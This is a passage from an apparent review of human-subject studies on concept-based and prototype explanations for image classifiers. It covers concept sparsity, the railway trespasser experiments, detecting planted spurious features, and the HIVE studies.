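Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, say the preference for short explanations drove the development of "sparse" bottleneck models, in which only a few concepts contribute to each decision. Apart from how much people can take in, sparsity matters because high accuracy is no evidence that a large bottleneck uses its concepts as named. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier bottleneck whose "concepts" were random, untrained numbers. With enough of them, the final layer could recover the accuracy of an ordinary network. *VLG-CBM* (2024) therefore compares models at a fixed average number of concepts with non-zero weights per class, for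 example five.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* proposes instead to count the concepts needed to account for a given share of a decision. In the hotel room above, the four contributions have a total size of 4.2 + 1.3 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 7.1. The bed and the sofa make up 5.5 of this, so two of the formula's 37 concepts account for 77% of the decision. This count is closer to what a user has to read. A system can also have many concepts but show only a few. In *ConSim*, some models had 500 concepts, but the language models standing in for users saw only those above an importance threshold.

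### Choosing the concepts for the user

Papers differ in how they choose which concepts to show. Bogani and colleagues chose six in advance that distinguish the two sparrows in their study. *AnyBottle* (2026) keeps only the concepts needed to reproduce an existing model's behaviour. *Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) selects a new set for every photograph. Its bird model starts with 28 concepts, such as wing colour and bill shape, and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the model least uncertain about the species. With six concepts left, the model named 76.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 75.3% when it used all 28.

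When a simulated expert corrected randomly chosen concepts, each correction also raised accuracy more with a small set of concepts than with a large one, because each concept had more influence on the label.

Barker and colleagues then asked whether people could choose the concepts themselves. Thirty online participants each looked at 30 photographs and ticked the concepts they considered relevant to identifying the bird. The number of ticks varied widely between people and between photographs, so no single list length would have suited everyone. The model was less accurate when it used only the concepts people had ticked than when it used the same number of concepts picked at random. People often chose general features such as shape and bill length. They rarely chose nape colour or under-tail colour, and some said such terms were hard to understand.

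These selections were poor for the model but may still suit a person who has to check its work. A user who doesn't know what a nape is can't tell whether the model has its colour right, however informative that colour is. The participants were not bird experts, who might have chosen differently. Barker and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions with the six concepts the model selects.

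Panousis and Marcos came closer to such a test. They showed 50 people 30 images each, along with the concepts a model had used and how much each had contributed. Participants rated how likely the model was to have classified the image correctly, from "almost sure it's WRONG" to "almost sure it's RIGHT". Each model's trust score was its average rating.

Panousis and Marcos built models whose concept lists differed greatly in length and quality. One bird model used about 11 of 312 possible attributes per photograph, and 54% of those matched the human annotations. Another used about 51, of which only 15% matched, but it identified the species correctly more often (83.2% against 77.5%). In the human study, trust correlated more strongly with the share of correct concepts (0.94) than with the shortness of the list (0.63). The second correlation could be due to chance, because the published statistics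 imply that Panousis and Marcos compared only eight models.

Panousis and Marcos report that shortness had no detectable effect on trust once they controlled for Clarity, their own quality score. But Clarity includes shortness, along with the share of correct concepts and the model's accuracy, so this analysis cannot isolate the effect of length. The trust score also doesn't measure whether participants were right to trust a prediction. Participants did not place more trust in models that classified more images correctly, and if anything they trusted them less (a correlation of −0.47, which could also be due to chance).

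## How specific concepts should be: the railway trespasser experiments

A concept can be too broad or too narrow to be useful. For an AI that judges whether people pictured near railway tracks are in danger, "person close to the tracks" would be a sensible concept. "Person outdoors" would be too broad, because it also covers people who are safe. "Person close to these tracks, in front of this hedge" would be too narrow, because a model that learned it might do very well on pictures from that spot but miss someone in equal danger elsewhere.

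In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) distinguish two ways models come to depend on such details. In overfitting, a model uses irrelevant features in addition to the relevant ones, for example because it was trained for too long. In shortcut learning, it uses irrelevant features instead of the relevant ones, usually because the two occurred together in the training data. The classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them had learned a shortcut.

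One way to reveal this is to show the user other pictures from the dataset that activate the model in a similar way. The user must work out the concept from what these pictures have in common. If they show people close to the tracks in many different places, the model presumably uses the distance to the tracks and ignores the place. If the place is always the same, the model probably uses that too. If a dataset had ten equally common backgrounds and the model ignored them, five such pictures would all match the original's background only about once in 100,000 cases. The repetition is therefore a strong warning, provided the user notices it and knows it is a bad sign.

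Romy Müller, a researcher in engineering psychology at TU Dresden, has run two experiments on how people judge such pictures. Both are part of a project on how explanations can improve the safety evaluation of railway AI (TU Dresden, 2023).

### General concepts and systematic mistakes

*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) reports the earlier experiment, in which 33 people without railway expertise rated a simulated AI on 60 trials. In each trial, they saw a picture with the AI's verdict, "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and said whether it was correct. They then saw five snippets of other railway pictures, which supposedly showed what the AI had seen, and rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

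Müller put the snippets together by hand to create five types of concept. The table describes the snippets for a picture of a person walking on the tracks. The ratings are averages over this scene and five others.

| Type of concept | What the snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| General | People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
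| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside, across or away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Müller had expected the general concept to do best, because being on the tracks matters more for danger than what the person is doing there. But participants rated it 8 points below the precise concept and no higher than the wrong action, a systematic mistake. They were much harsher when the snippets varied in people's position relative to the tracks, so they did object to an overly broad concept, at least when it left out the most important feature.

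Participants may have overlooked what people in the snippets were doing. Fewer than 40% of the short labels they wrote for the concepts mentioned an action. They may also have thought the AI was supposed to find the most similar pictures it could. When they commented on how much the snippets differed, they mostly complained that the differences were too large, and nobody complained that a concept was too precise. But comments on these differences appeared in only 4.2% of the explanations they gave for their ratings, so this evidence is weak. Müller also suggests that the precise concepts may already have been general enough, since the people in them differed in identity and clothing.

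The AI's verdict affected the ratings far more than whether the concepts were precise or general. When the AI called a scene dangerous and showed precise concepts, its average rating was 90.8 if participants agreed with the verdict and 40.7 if they disagreed.

The experiment can't show whether people undervalue generality, because the action was not clearly irrelevant. In one scene, a person close to the tracks was looking away, while the "wrong action" snippets showed people looking at the train, a difference that could determine whether someone gets hurt. But in the scene in the table, standing on the tracks is about as dangerous as walking on them, so a participant who thought only about danger had little reason to mark down the wrong action.

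### Keeping or varying the background

Müller and Klausing therefore added a feature that should not have mattered. They took all their pictures at a railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only superficially. They recruited 59 participants through their university to rate a simulated AI on 128 trials. As before, participants judged the AI's verdict, then saw five concept images and rated the AI's performance. This time the images showed whole scenes.

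The five concept images either kept or varied each of four features of the original picture: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person faced, the person's action, and the background. A kept feature matched the original in all five images, while a varied one matched it in only two or three. This gives 16 combinations, each of which appeared on eight trials.

Participants first watched a five-and-a-half-minute video about this type of explanation. The video used the example of recognising a dog to explain that concept images can be too different from the original or too similar to it, and that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images. Participants who applied this advice should have given higher ratings when the background varied.

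| Feature | Same | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants preferred sameness in all three relevant features, most strongly for distance. For the background, the difference was not statistically significant. The published statistics imply a margin of error from about zero to three points in favour of sameness, which makes any sizeable average preference for varied backgrounds unlikely.

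An average near zero could hide opposing preferences, so Müller and Klausing also looked at individuals. For 40 of the 59 participants, the average ratings for same and varied backgrounds differed by less than five points, so most people were indifferent. Another 14 preferred the same background by at least five points, and only 5 showed an equally clear preference for varied backgrounds, which the video recommended. The evidence that more people preferred the same background than varied ones is weaker, since a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two preferences were equally common.

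Müller and Klausing conclude that participants seemed indifferent to overfitting and even encouraged shortcut learning. Their conclusion about overfitting is well supported. When the concept images kept all three relevant features, as they would for an overfitted model, also keeping the background made no detectable difference.

The evidence for the claim about shortcut learning is weaker. Participants gave reliably higher ratings to repeated backgrounds in two of the eight combinations of constant or varied distance, direction and action. In both, the distance varied and the action stayed the same. But in the purest case of shortcut learning, where only the background stays the same, the preference was not statistically significant. The interactions behind these comparisons were also only just significant.

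### Why people might not mind

One explanation Müller and Klausing propose is that participants answered an easier question. They may have asked whether the background matters for danger, rather than whether the AI relied on it, and ignored the background after deciding that it doesn't matter. Müller found something similar in a study of an AI that detected people near railways. Participants rated the AI lower when it missed people who were in danger, even though she had told them it couldn't judge danger.

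Müller and Klausing also suggest, more speculatively, that people may read the images as they would an explanation from another person. Someone pointing out a difference in direction might well keep the background constant so that it doesn't distract. A repeated background would then look like a sign of a clear explanation.

The on-screen question may also have contributed, because it asked how well the AI had done its job, which was to judge the picture shown. A participant could notice the repeated background, suspect that the AI would fail on other pictures, and still rate it highly for getting this one right. Participants in this experiment wrote no labels or comments, so there is no way to separate those who missed the repetition from those who saw it and didn't mind.

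Participants also did not have to act on their ratings, for example by deciding whether to install the AI at another station. A more direct test would be counterfactual simulation, in which participants predict the AI's verdict on the same person in front of a different background.

Participants also had no chance to see why the background mattered, because the AI was simulated. Every set of pictures appeared once with the verdict "dangerous" and once with "not dangerous", so the AI's mistakes were unrelated to whether the background repeated. A real model that had learned a shortcut would make more mistakes in unfamiliar places, and an attentive user might eventually notice that the mistakes were more common there.

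The "same" and "varied" conditions also differed less than their names suggest, because two or three of the five images in the "varied" condition still had the same background as the original. With ten equally common backgrounds, a model that ignored the background would produce two or more matches only about 8% of the time. A careful participant could therefore have suspected the AI of using the background in both conditions, and so had less reason to rate them differently.

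Participants had to compare several whole scenes and notice what stayed the same. This was harder than the task in experiments where explanations helped people catch a model using a feature such as a watermark on an X-ray, because an explanation can show a watermark by itself. Müller and Klausing expect real cases to be harder still, since an exact background would rarely repeat. The concept images might instead all come from rural areas, or all show sunny weather.

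It is unclear how railway experts would respond. Müller and Schmidt describe in *Beyond object identification* (2025) how train drivers consider a person's actions and likely intentions, and draw inferences from the surroundings. That might help them see that a repeated background at a testing facility carries no information about danger. It might also make them more willing to accept an AI that uses the background, because the background often matters on a real line.

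Müller had suggested after the earlier experiment that people might value generality more if they knew about overfitting. The second experiment included a video explaining overfitting, but people still showed no preference for varied backgrounds. The experiment had no comparison group without the video, so the video may have helped a little. Longer training with pictures of an AI failing in a new place might help more.

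### Other tests of broad and narrow concepts

Few other experiments vary the breadth of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied only how many concepts people saw, but Fel and colleagues compared the concepts that CRAFT found with narrower ones it made by splitting them. They showed people a crop that belonged to both a broad concept and a narrow one, and asked which concept's group of crops it fitted better. Machine-learning experts chose the narrow group 76% of the time and lay people 75%. This is unsurprising, because CRAFT forms the narrow group from crops that resemble each other more closely. The result shows that people find narrow concepts more coherent, but the experiment did not test whether those concepts help people predict when a model will fail.

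Broader concepts worked better in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, where participants had to apply a rule to new cases. They studied two examples of a category, such as flowers with a scent, each with an explanation of why it met the rule, and then classified six new flowers without explanations. One group's explanations used specific attributes, such as a habitat in water, while another's merged all the values with the same effect, such as "water or mud". The second group classified the new flowers more accurately, probably because an explanation that mentions only water doesn't show whether a flower in mud would also count. Each of these groups had only 19 people, and applying a correct rule is easier than working out whether an AI has learned a bad one.

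The usefulness ratings in that experiment did not reflect the gain in accuracy. Neither railway experiment tested how well people could predict the AI's verdicts, so both could have missed a similar benefit. People who disliked the general concepts might still have learned more from them about how the AI would treat a new scene.

Most evaluations don't look for such a benefit, because they judge concepts by their coherence. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants described concepts in one or two words. A concept scored well if people described it in similar terms and described other concepts of the same class differently. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* asked people to rate how consistent in meaning each concept's text examples were. "Person in front of this hedge" could score very well on such measures, because everyone would mention the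 hedge. Müller, in *The Trade-off Between Precision and Robustness in Explainable AI*, points out that evaluations usually aim to maximise coherence, even though a robust AI has to generalise. Developers who choose concepts by coherence alone may therefore favour ones that are too narrow.

Research on human categories suggests that people may find a middle level easiest to use. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that each hierarchy of concepts has a "basic level", at which people work faster and more accurately than with broader or narrower terms. Müller similarly suggests that people might prefer "walking" to a concept as narrow as "tiptoeing", and proposes experiments that vary the breadth of the concepts in small steps. But a developer can't choose a level only because people find it easiest. If a model relies on the hedge,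 the explanation "person close to the tracks" would be easier to understand but would hide the fault.

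## Finding a planted spurious feature with concept explanations

The railway experiments used a simulated AI, so it had no real shortcut for participants to find. Other researchers have trained real image classifiers that do have one. They plant a spurious feature in the training pictures, check that the model has come to rely on it, and then ask whether people can find it with the help of an explanation. With an ordinary classifier, nobody knows for certain which features determine the output, so researchers can't mark a participant who answers "it uses the background" right or wrong. Planting the feature gives them the right answer. (Researchers now do the same with language models, planting flaws for auditors to find.)

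### Planting a feature and checking that the model uses it

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The hand classifiers sorted X-rays into five age groups, from infancy to after puberty. To plant a spurious feature, the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the training X-rays of one group, children before puberty. The tag has no medical connection with a child's age, but a model can use it to identify the group without using the bones. For other models, the researchers used vertical stripes or a blurred background instead.

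A model may not learn every regularity in its training data, so the researchers have to test for it. Adebayo and colleagues take pictures that have no tag and that the model assigns to some other group. They add the tag and count how many change to the group linked with it:

spurious score = pictures that change to the linked group / all pictures tested

If a model's prediction changes to "before puberty" for 180 of 200 X-rays when the tag appears, its score for the tag is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 for a planted feature, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for every planted feature. The normal models are used to measure false alarms.

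### Peeky and Stretchy

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) planted subtler features. They wrote a program called Two4Two that draws two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is shifted towards the middle of the body on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy. Participants can learn to tell the animals apart within minutes, and they start with no beliefs about which features matter.

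The program sets the position of the legs on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 0.48 and 0.52, the animal is equally likely to be a Peeky or a Stretchy. In this range, Sixt and colleagues made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. Colour gradually became random as the leg positions became clearer. When the legs clearly identified the animal, Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly round ones, but block shape added no information when the legs were ambiguous. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

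To see what the trained model had learned, the researchers changed one attribute at a time. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the shape 3.9%. Bending the body, which should not have mattered, reversed 3.6%, almost as many as shape. Unlike bending, however, shape influenced the model's score in a consistent direction. A straight line relating the change in the attribute to the change in the score accounted for 93% of the variation for legs, 75% for colour and 31% for shape, but less than 1% for bending or background. The correct answer is therefore that legs, colour and shape are relevant, though a participant who dismissed shape would have been nearly right about its practical effect.

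Each participant studied 50 pictures in one of three arrangements. The simplest was a grid with no explanation beyond the model's output. Its five columns sorted the pictures by the model's prediction, from Peeky with high certainty, through uncertain, to Stretchy with high certainty.

The second arrangement showed concepts. The researchers factorised the activations of one of the network's layers, much as CRAFT does, and kept the five concepts most related to the model's score. Each row showed five pictures in which a concept was strongly present or strongly negative, with the corresponding region highlighted.

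The third showed counterfactual images, which are versions of a picture altered so that the model's output changes. The network was invertible, meaning that it can also run backwards and turn its internal numbers into a picture. It first converts a picture x into a list of numbers z = φ(x), and then computes a score:

score = w·z + b

Adding a multiple of w to z raises the score by a known amount, and running the network backwards shows what the picture would have to look like:

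altered picture = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

Each row of the display showed one animal changing in this way as α increased.

Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to the system, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Sixt and colleagues preregistered the study and recruited 240 people online. They kept 192 after removing those whose written reasons showed carelessness or a serious misunderstanding.

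| Attribute | Correct answer | Grid | Concepts | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 45.8% | 100.0% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 32.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 32.2% | 90.3% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 18.6% | 79.0% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 32.2% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 32.2% | 84.5% |

The concept group did far worse than the grid group, and worse than guessing on every attribute. Someone who called everything relevant would have scored 60%. In the concept group, 81% wrongly called the background relevant and 68% wrongly called the colour irrelevant. The concepts seem to have misled the group, because people who had learned nothing would not have been wrong so consistently.

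The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 21 of 80 from the concept group and 9 of 80 from the grid group. Removing more people from the concept group probably made its result look better than it was.

### Why the grid beat the concepts

Participants using the grid could judge whether colour mattered by comparing the animals at the "Peeky" end with those at the "Stretchy" end. The concept rows did not allow this comparison because they had no class labels. Sixt and colleagues left the labels off because even the best concepts correlated only weakly with the model's score (0.21 to 0.34), so a row linked to Peeky would have included some Stretchies. The experiment therefore compared concepts against information about the model's output, and did not test whether adding concepts to the grid would help.

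Highlighting a region can't separate attributes that occupy the same place, such as an animal's colour, block shape and legs. One participant complained that every picture had at least the whole animal highlighted. Comparing a concept's example pictures should have revealed the attribute they shared, but so many attributes varied at once that the shared one was hard to pick out. Many participants also expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time.

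These difficulties explain why people missed the colour better than they explain why so many chose the background. The highlighting may have contributed to people choosing the background. It came from a layer that divides the picture into only an 8 by 8 grid, so a highlighted region could easily extend beyond the animal.

Sixt and colleagues had predicted that concepts would do worse than the grid, and they designed the animals partly to challenge methods that highlight regions. They argue that real pictures pose the same challenge, since features such as race and gender overlap in photographs of faces. Their results are less informative about a feature like a hospital tag, which occupies its own part of the image. They also tested only one method of finding concepts, which they had to alter because the original doesn't allow negative numbers and their network's layers contained them. Concepts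 from another network might have been clearer.

In a preliminary study with the grid alone, only 49% of 43 participants found the colour bias. Their written reasons suggest that many expected a relevant attribute to separate the animals perfectly, so they ruled out colour when they saw blue Stretchies as well as blue Peekies. Those who reasoned that Peekies were more likely to be blue had more success. Expecting perfect separation would also mislead people outside the laboratory, because real spurious features are rarely present in every picture of a class.

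The counterfactual images helped with colour, apparently because each row showed the same animal changing. But they also changed the background slightly, by about 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who mentioned the background change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. The gains on legs and colour and the loss on background were all statistically significant, although the researchers had not planned those comparisons. Overall, the counterfactual group's lead over the grid group could have been due to chance.

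### With and without a warning

Sixt and colleagues gave every participant the list of attributes to consider, which an engineer who receives a finished model doesn't have. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who has to approve a knee arthritis model for a hospital without knowing that it relies on a tag in the X-rays. To imitate situations with and without prior knowledge, they told only some participants about possible spurious features.

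They compared three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces an attribution map. TCAV gives each concept a score, as in the earlier sparrow example. The third ranks training examples by their estimated influence on the model's prediction for a given picture, so a dog photograph with a tag might bring up other tagged dogs. A control group saw only the predictions.

Before the human study, the researchers ran computational tests of how much the explanations could reveal. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, but it did not detect reliance on the blur even when they tested for it. The researchers then left out the planted feature and compared only the scores for ordinary concepts, which for the hand X-rays were the wrist, two forearm bones and groups of finger joints. They could not detect a difference between normal and spurious models.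 A radiologist listing concepts from medical knowledge would include the wrist and the joints but would have no reason to add the hospital's tag.

The attribution maps had a different weakness, which was that they highlighted the tag even for models that did not use it. For the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The maps scored 0.76 for the spurious models and 0.73 for the normal models, so a person looking at them would have had little basis for telling the two kinds of model apart.

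In the human study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They included 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and 52 people who said they had no familiarity with machine learning, although Adebayo and colleagues refer to practitioners. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
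|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who knew about possible spurious features and saw TCAV scores gave the spurious model a median rating of 2, the only median in the table on the negative side of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV was effective, and only for a visible feature that people had been told about. Later papers can therefore cite the study as evidence that concept explanations help people find known spurious features, even though its title says explanations may be ineffective for unknown ones.

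The ratings from people who had not been told about the spurious feature are less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. With TCAV, their median rating for the spurious model was 3, one point below the control group's, and the paper reports the difference as statistically significant. The same was true of the other two explanations. Adebayo and colleagues count these as failures because people who give a neutral rating haven't rejected the model. That is a reasonable standard for a hospital deciding whether to install a model, but the explanations may have made people somewhat more hesitant.

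The informed TCAV group's success also looks more modest when its ratings of the two models are compared. Its median rating was one point lower for the spurious model than for the normal one, the same gap as in the uninformed TCAV group. The warning seems to have lowered both ratings without helping people tell the models apart, though medians on a five-point scale could hide an improvement. The two-point difference from the informed control group is larger partly because that group rated the spurious model above the normal one, which is the wrong order and may be due to chance.

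A participant's recommendation doesn't directly show whether they noticed the tag. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may have noticed it and not minded, while others may have rated the model lower for an unrelated reason. Sixt and colleagues decided against asking whether a model was fit for use because participants in their pilot studies approved models they knew to be biased.

### A black border around the picture

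People did much better with a concept explanation in an experiment by Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method, known as CRP, starts from the model's output and distributes the score backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

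share passed from unit j to unit i = (contribution of i to j / total input to j) × share held by j

If a unit holds 10 points and received inputs of 3 and 1, it passes back 7.5 and 2.5 points. Repeating this back to the pixels gives an ordinary attribution map. CRP keeps only the points that flow through one chosen part of a layer, which the researchers treat as a concept, so each concept gets its own map. To show what the concept means, CRP adds crops from other pictures in which that part of the network contributed most to a prediction.

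The planted feature was a 9-pixel-wide black border around pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Achtibat and colleagues trained one model with the border on pictures from 30 randomly chosen classes, so that it could use the border as a clue. They trained another with the border on every picture, which made the border useless as a clue. To check whether each model relied on the border, they cropped it out. In the pictures chosen for the study, this lowered the first model's score for the class by 31% on average and changed the second model's by less than 2%.

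The participants were 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each of five kinds of explanation. Each saw 14 pictures, seven from each model, and answered whether the border had affected the prediction. Since every picture had a border, they could not answer from the picture alone, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Rated clarity |
|---|---|---|
| CRP concepts | 80.9% | 64.1% |
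| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 67.7% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.6% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 70.7% |

CRP's 17-point lead over Grad-CAM, the best attribution map, is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Participants using CRP recognised the border's influence in 89% of the cases where it existed, but also reported it in 27% of the cases where it did not. In a typical session, they identified about six of the seven real cases and raised about two false alarms. With Grad-CAM, the false alarm rate was 47%.

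The CRP group gave its explanations the lowest average rating for clarity. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information overwhelmed some people. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident but did little better than guessing.

It is unclear which part of the CRP explanation helped. The other groups saw a single map, while the CRP group saw four concepts, each with its own map, crops and a suggested name. A program generated the names, and the researchers refined them where they thought necessary. A name that mentioned a frame or an edge would have brought participants close to the answer, so part of the advantage may come from the names. A group that saw the maps and crops without names would have shown whether it did.

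### Why the border was easier to find

The border is at the edge of the picture, away from the object the model has to name, so an explanation only has to separate the edge from the middle. A crop containing a black strip is also easy to interpret. In the Two4Two pictures, however, the informative colour covers the same blocks as the legs and the block shape. The hospital tag is more like the border. The blurred background has a location too, but it has no outline or object that a person could recognise in a crop.

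The planted features also differed in strength. In Adebayo and colleagues' spurious models, adding the feature changed the prediction to the linked class for more than 85% of the tested pictures. Changing an animal's colour in Two4Two reversed only 7% of predictions. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one test adds a feature and the other alters one, but the colour bias was clearly much weaker. A method that reveals a strong shortcut may still miss a weak one, which can cause mistakes in ambiguous cases.

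What participants had to do depended most on the question they were asked. Achtibat and colleagues asked only about the border. Sixt and colleagues asked about five attributes, two of them irrelevant, so participants had to decide which ones mattered. The uninformed group in Adebayo and colleagues' study had to think of the tag themselves. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that knowing about the border may have affected their results, and call for separate tests of how well explanations work on unexplored models.

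### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

TCAV suits a user who wants to confirm a specific suspicion, such as that the model uses the tag, because the user chooses which concept to test. It doesn't suggest concepts, so a user looking for an unsuspected fault first has to come across the feature some other way.

Methods that find their own concepts might fill this gap, if the planted feature is among them. Adebayo and colleagues examined ACE, which cuts pictures into segments before grouping them. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it failed for the stripes and the blur.

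Newer methods have had more success. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a program that generates verbal concepts for a collection of 29,967 skin images, in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside harmless lesions. The program produced concepts such as "green circular patch" without being given the names of any artefacts. When the researchers used these concepts to filter the training images and retrained the classifier, the share of cancers that it misjudged after they inserted a patch fell from 74.9% to 59.9%. But they used existing labels for the patches to decide which groups of concepts to filter out, so they already knew which feature to remove.

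Someone without such labels has to recognise the suspicious concept in a list. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to do this. One dataset contained land birds and water birds that could usually be told apart by their backgrounds. For one model, participants read a list of named concepts, including "beach", "harbor", "forest" and parts of birds. For another, they looked at patches of training pictures. They marked the concepts that seemed spurious, and the researchers removed those concepts.

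This task is closer to discovery than a question about a black border, because participants were not told which feature was spurious. They still knew to look for spurious concepts, though, and most people can tell that a beach is not part of a bird, whereas recognising a medical artefact may require a specialist.

Removing the marked concepts did not reliably repair the models. Enouen and Galhotra measured accuracy on the group of pictures where a model did worst, such as water birds on land. After the removal, this accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4% for the model with patches and fell from 25.8% to 13.9% for the model with named concepts, though the drop varied greatly between sessions. They suggest that the model with named concepts had too few useful concepts left. When they used the participants' choices to reweight and alter the training pictures before retraining, accuracy rose to 79.4%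 for the model with patches and 51.9% for the model with named concepts.

An automated method might shorten the list of concepts that people have to check. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes examining how a concept's strength changes when a small adjustment corrects the model's mistakes. If a model recognises water birds by the water, the adjustment tends to strengthen the "water" concept when the model missed a water bird on land, and to weaken it when the model mistook a land bird for a water bird. Concepts that describe the bird itself show much less of this asymmetry. The method needs no labels for the spurious feature, and suppressing the concepts it picked out improved accuracy on the worst group in two standard datasets. Researchers already knew about the spurious features in both datasets, so these results don't show whether the method can find an unknown one.

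Even if a method shows a user the right concept, the user still has to recognize it as a fault. Most participants in the second railway experiment were indifferent to a repeated background, even though a video had warned them about too much similarity. A direct test of discovery would show people a model's concepts without a warning or checklist and ask them to describe what, if anything, is wrong with the model. Of the three planted-feature experiments with scored answers or ratings, only Adebayo and colleagues' included people who had not been warned. With TCAV, those people moved from recommending the spurious model to being undecided about it.

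## Prototype explanations and confidence in wrong predictions: the HIVE studies

Looking for a planted feature means judging a model as a whole, but people who use a model at work mostly have to judge one prediction at a time, and even a model without a hidden shortcut gets some predictions wrong. In *HIVE* ("Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations"), Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. The first author is not the Kim who developed TCAV. The researchers ran 19 experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 50 workers each, 950 people in all. They say they were the first to test ProtoPNet and a related model, ProtoTree, on people.

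### Two ways to use a prototype

As in the earlier example of the clay-coloured sparrow, ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarity scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total. A full explanation for one species shows ten prototypes, each with its source photograph, a heatmap, a similarity score and a weight.

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each branching point, the model compares one prototype with the picture. If the similarity is above a threshold, the prototype counts as present and the model takes one branch; otherwise it counts as absent and the model takes the other. Each path through the tree ends in a species. For our Savannah sparrow, the final two tests might use a striped chest and a warm-coloured eyebrow, both with a threshold of 0.5. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, the stripes count as present and the eyebrow as absent, so the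 model answers "Savannah sparrow". If the eyebrow had scored 0.6, the answer would have been "Le Conte's sparrow".

These prototypes don't belong to any one species, and the absence of a prototype also counts as evidence. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) trained a small tree on pictures of simple shapes. The tree recognised one class by the absence of two prototypes, which ruled out the other two classes.

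ProtoPNet's and ProtoTree's explanations were both too complicated for lay people. The bird version of ProtoTree, for example, has 511 branching points and can take up to ten steps to reach a label. Kim and colleagues therefore removed most of the technical detail from ProtoPNet's explanations and kept the pairs of prototype and matching region. In the main task for ProtoTree, they showed the model's path up to the last two tests and let participants do those two themselves to arrive at one of four species.

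### One prediction or four

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. This task exposes confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for an answer already given. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

In the distinction task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation, and chose the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Comparing four explanations reduces confirmation bias because the task doesn't favor any one answer at the start. In both tasks, the researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They used birds partly for the same reason, since few lay people can tell 200 species apart.

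Besides the prototype models, the studies tested two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a model that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture and shows it as a heatmap. The table gives the results for birds, and its last column covers only pictures that the model classified correctly.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice out of four |
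|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

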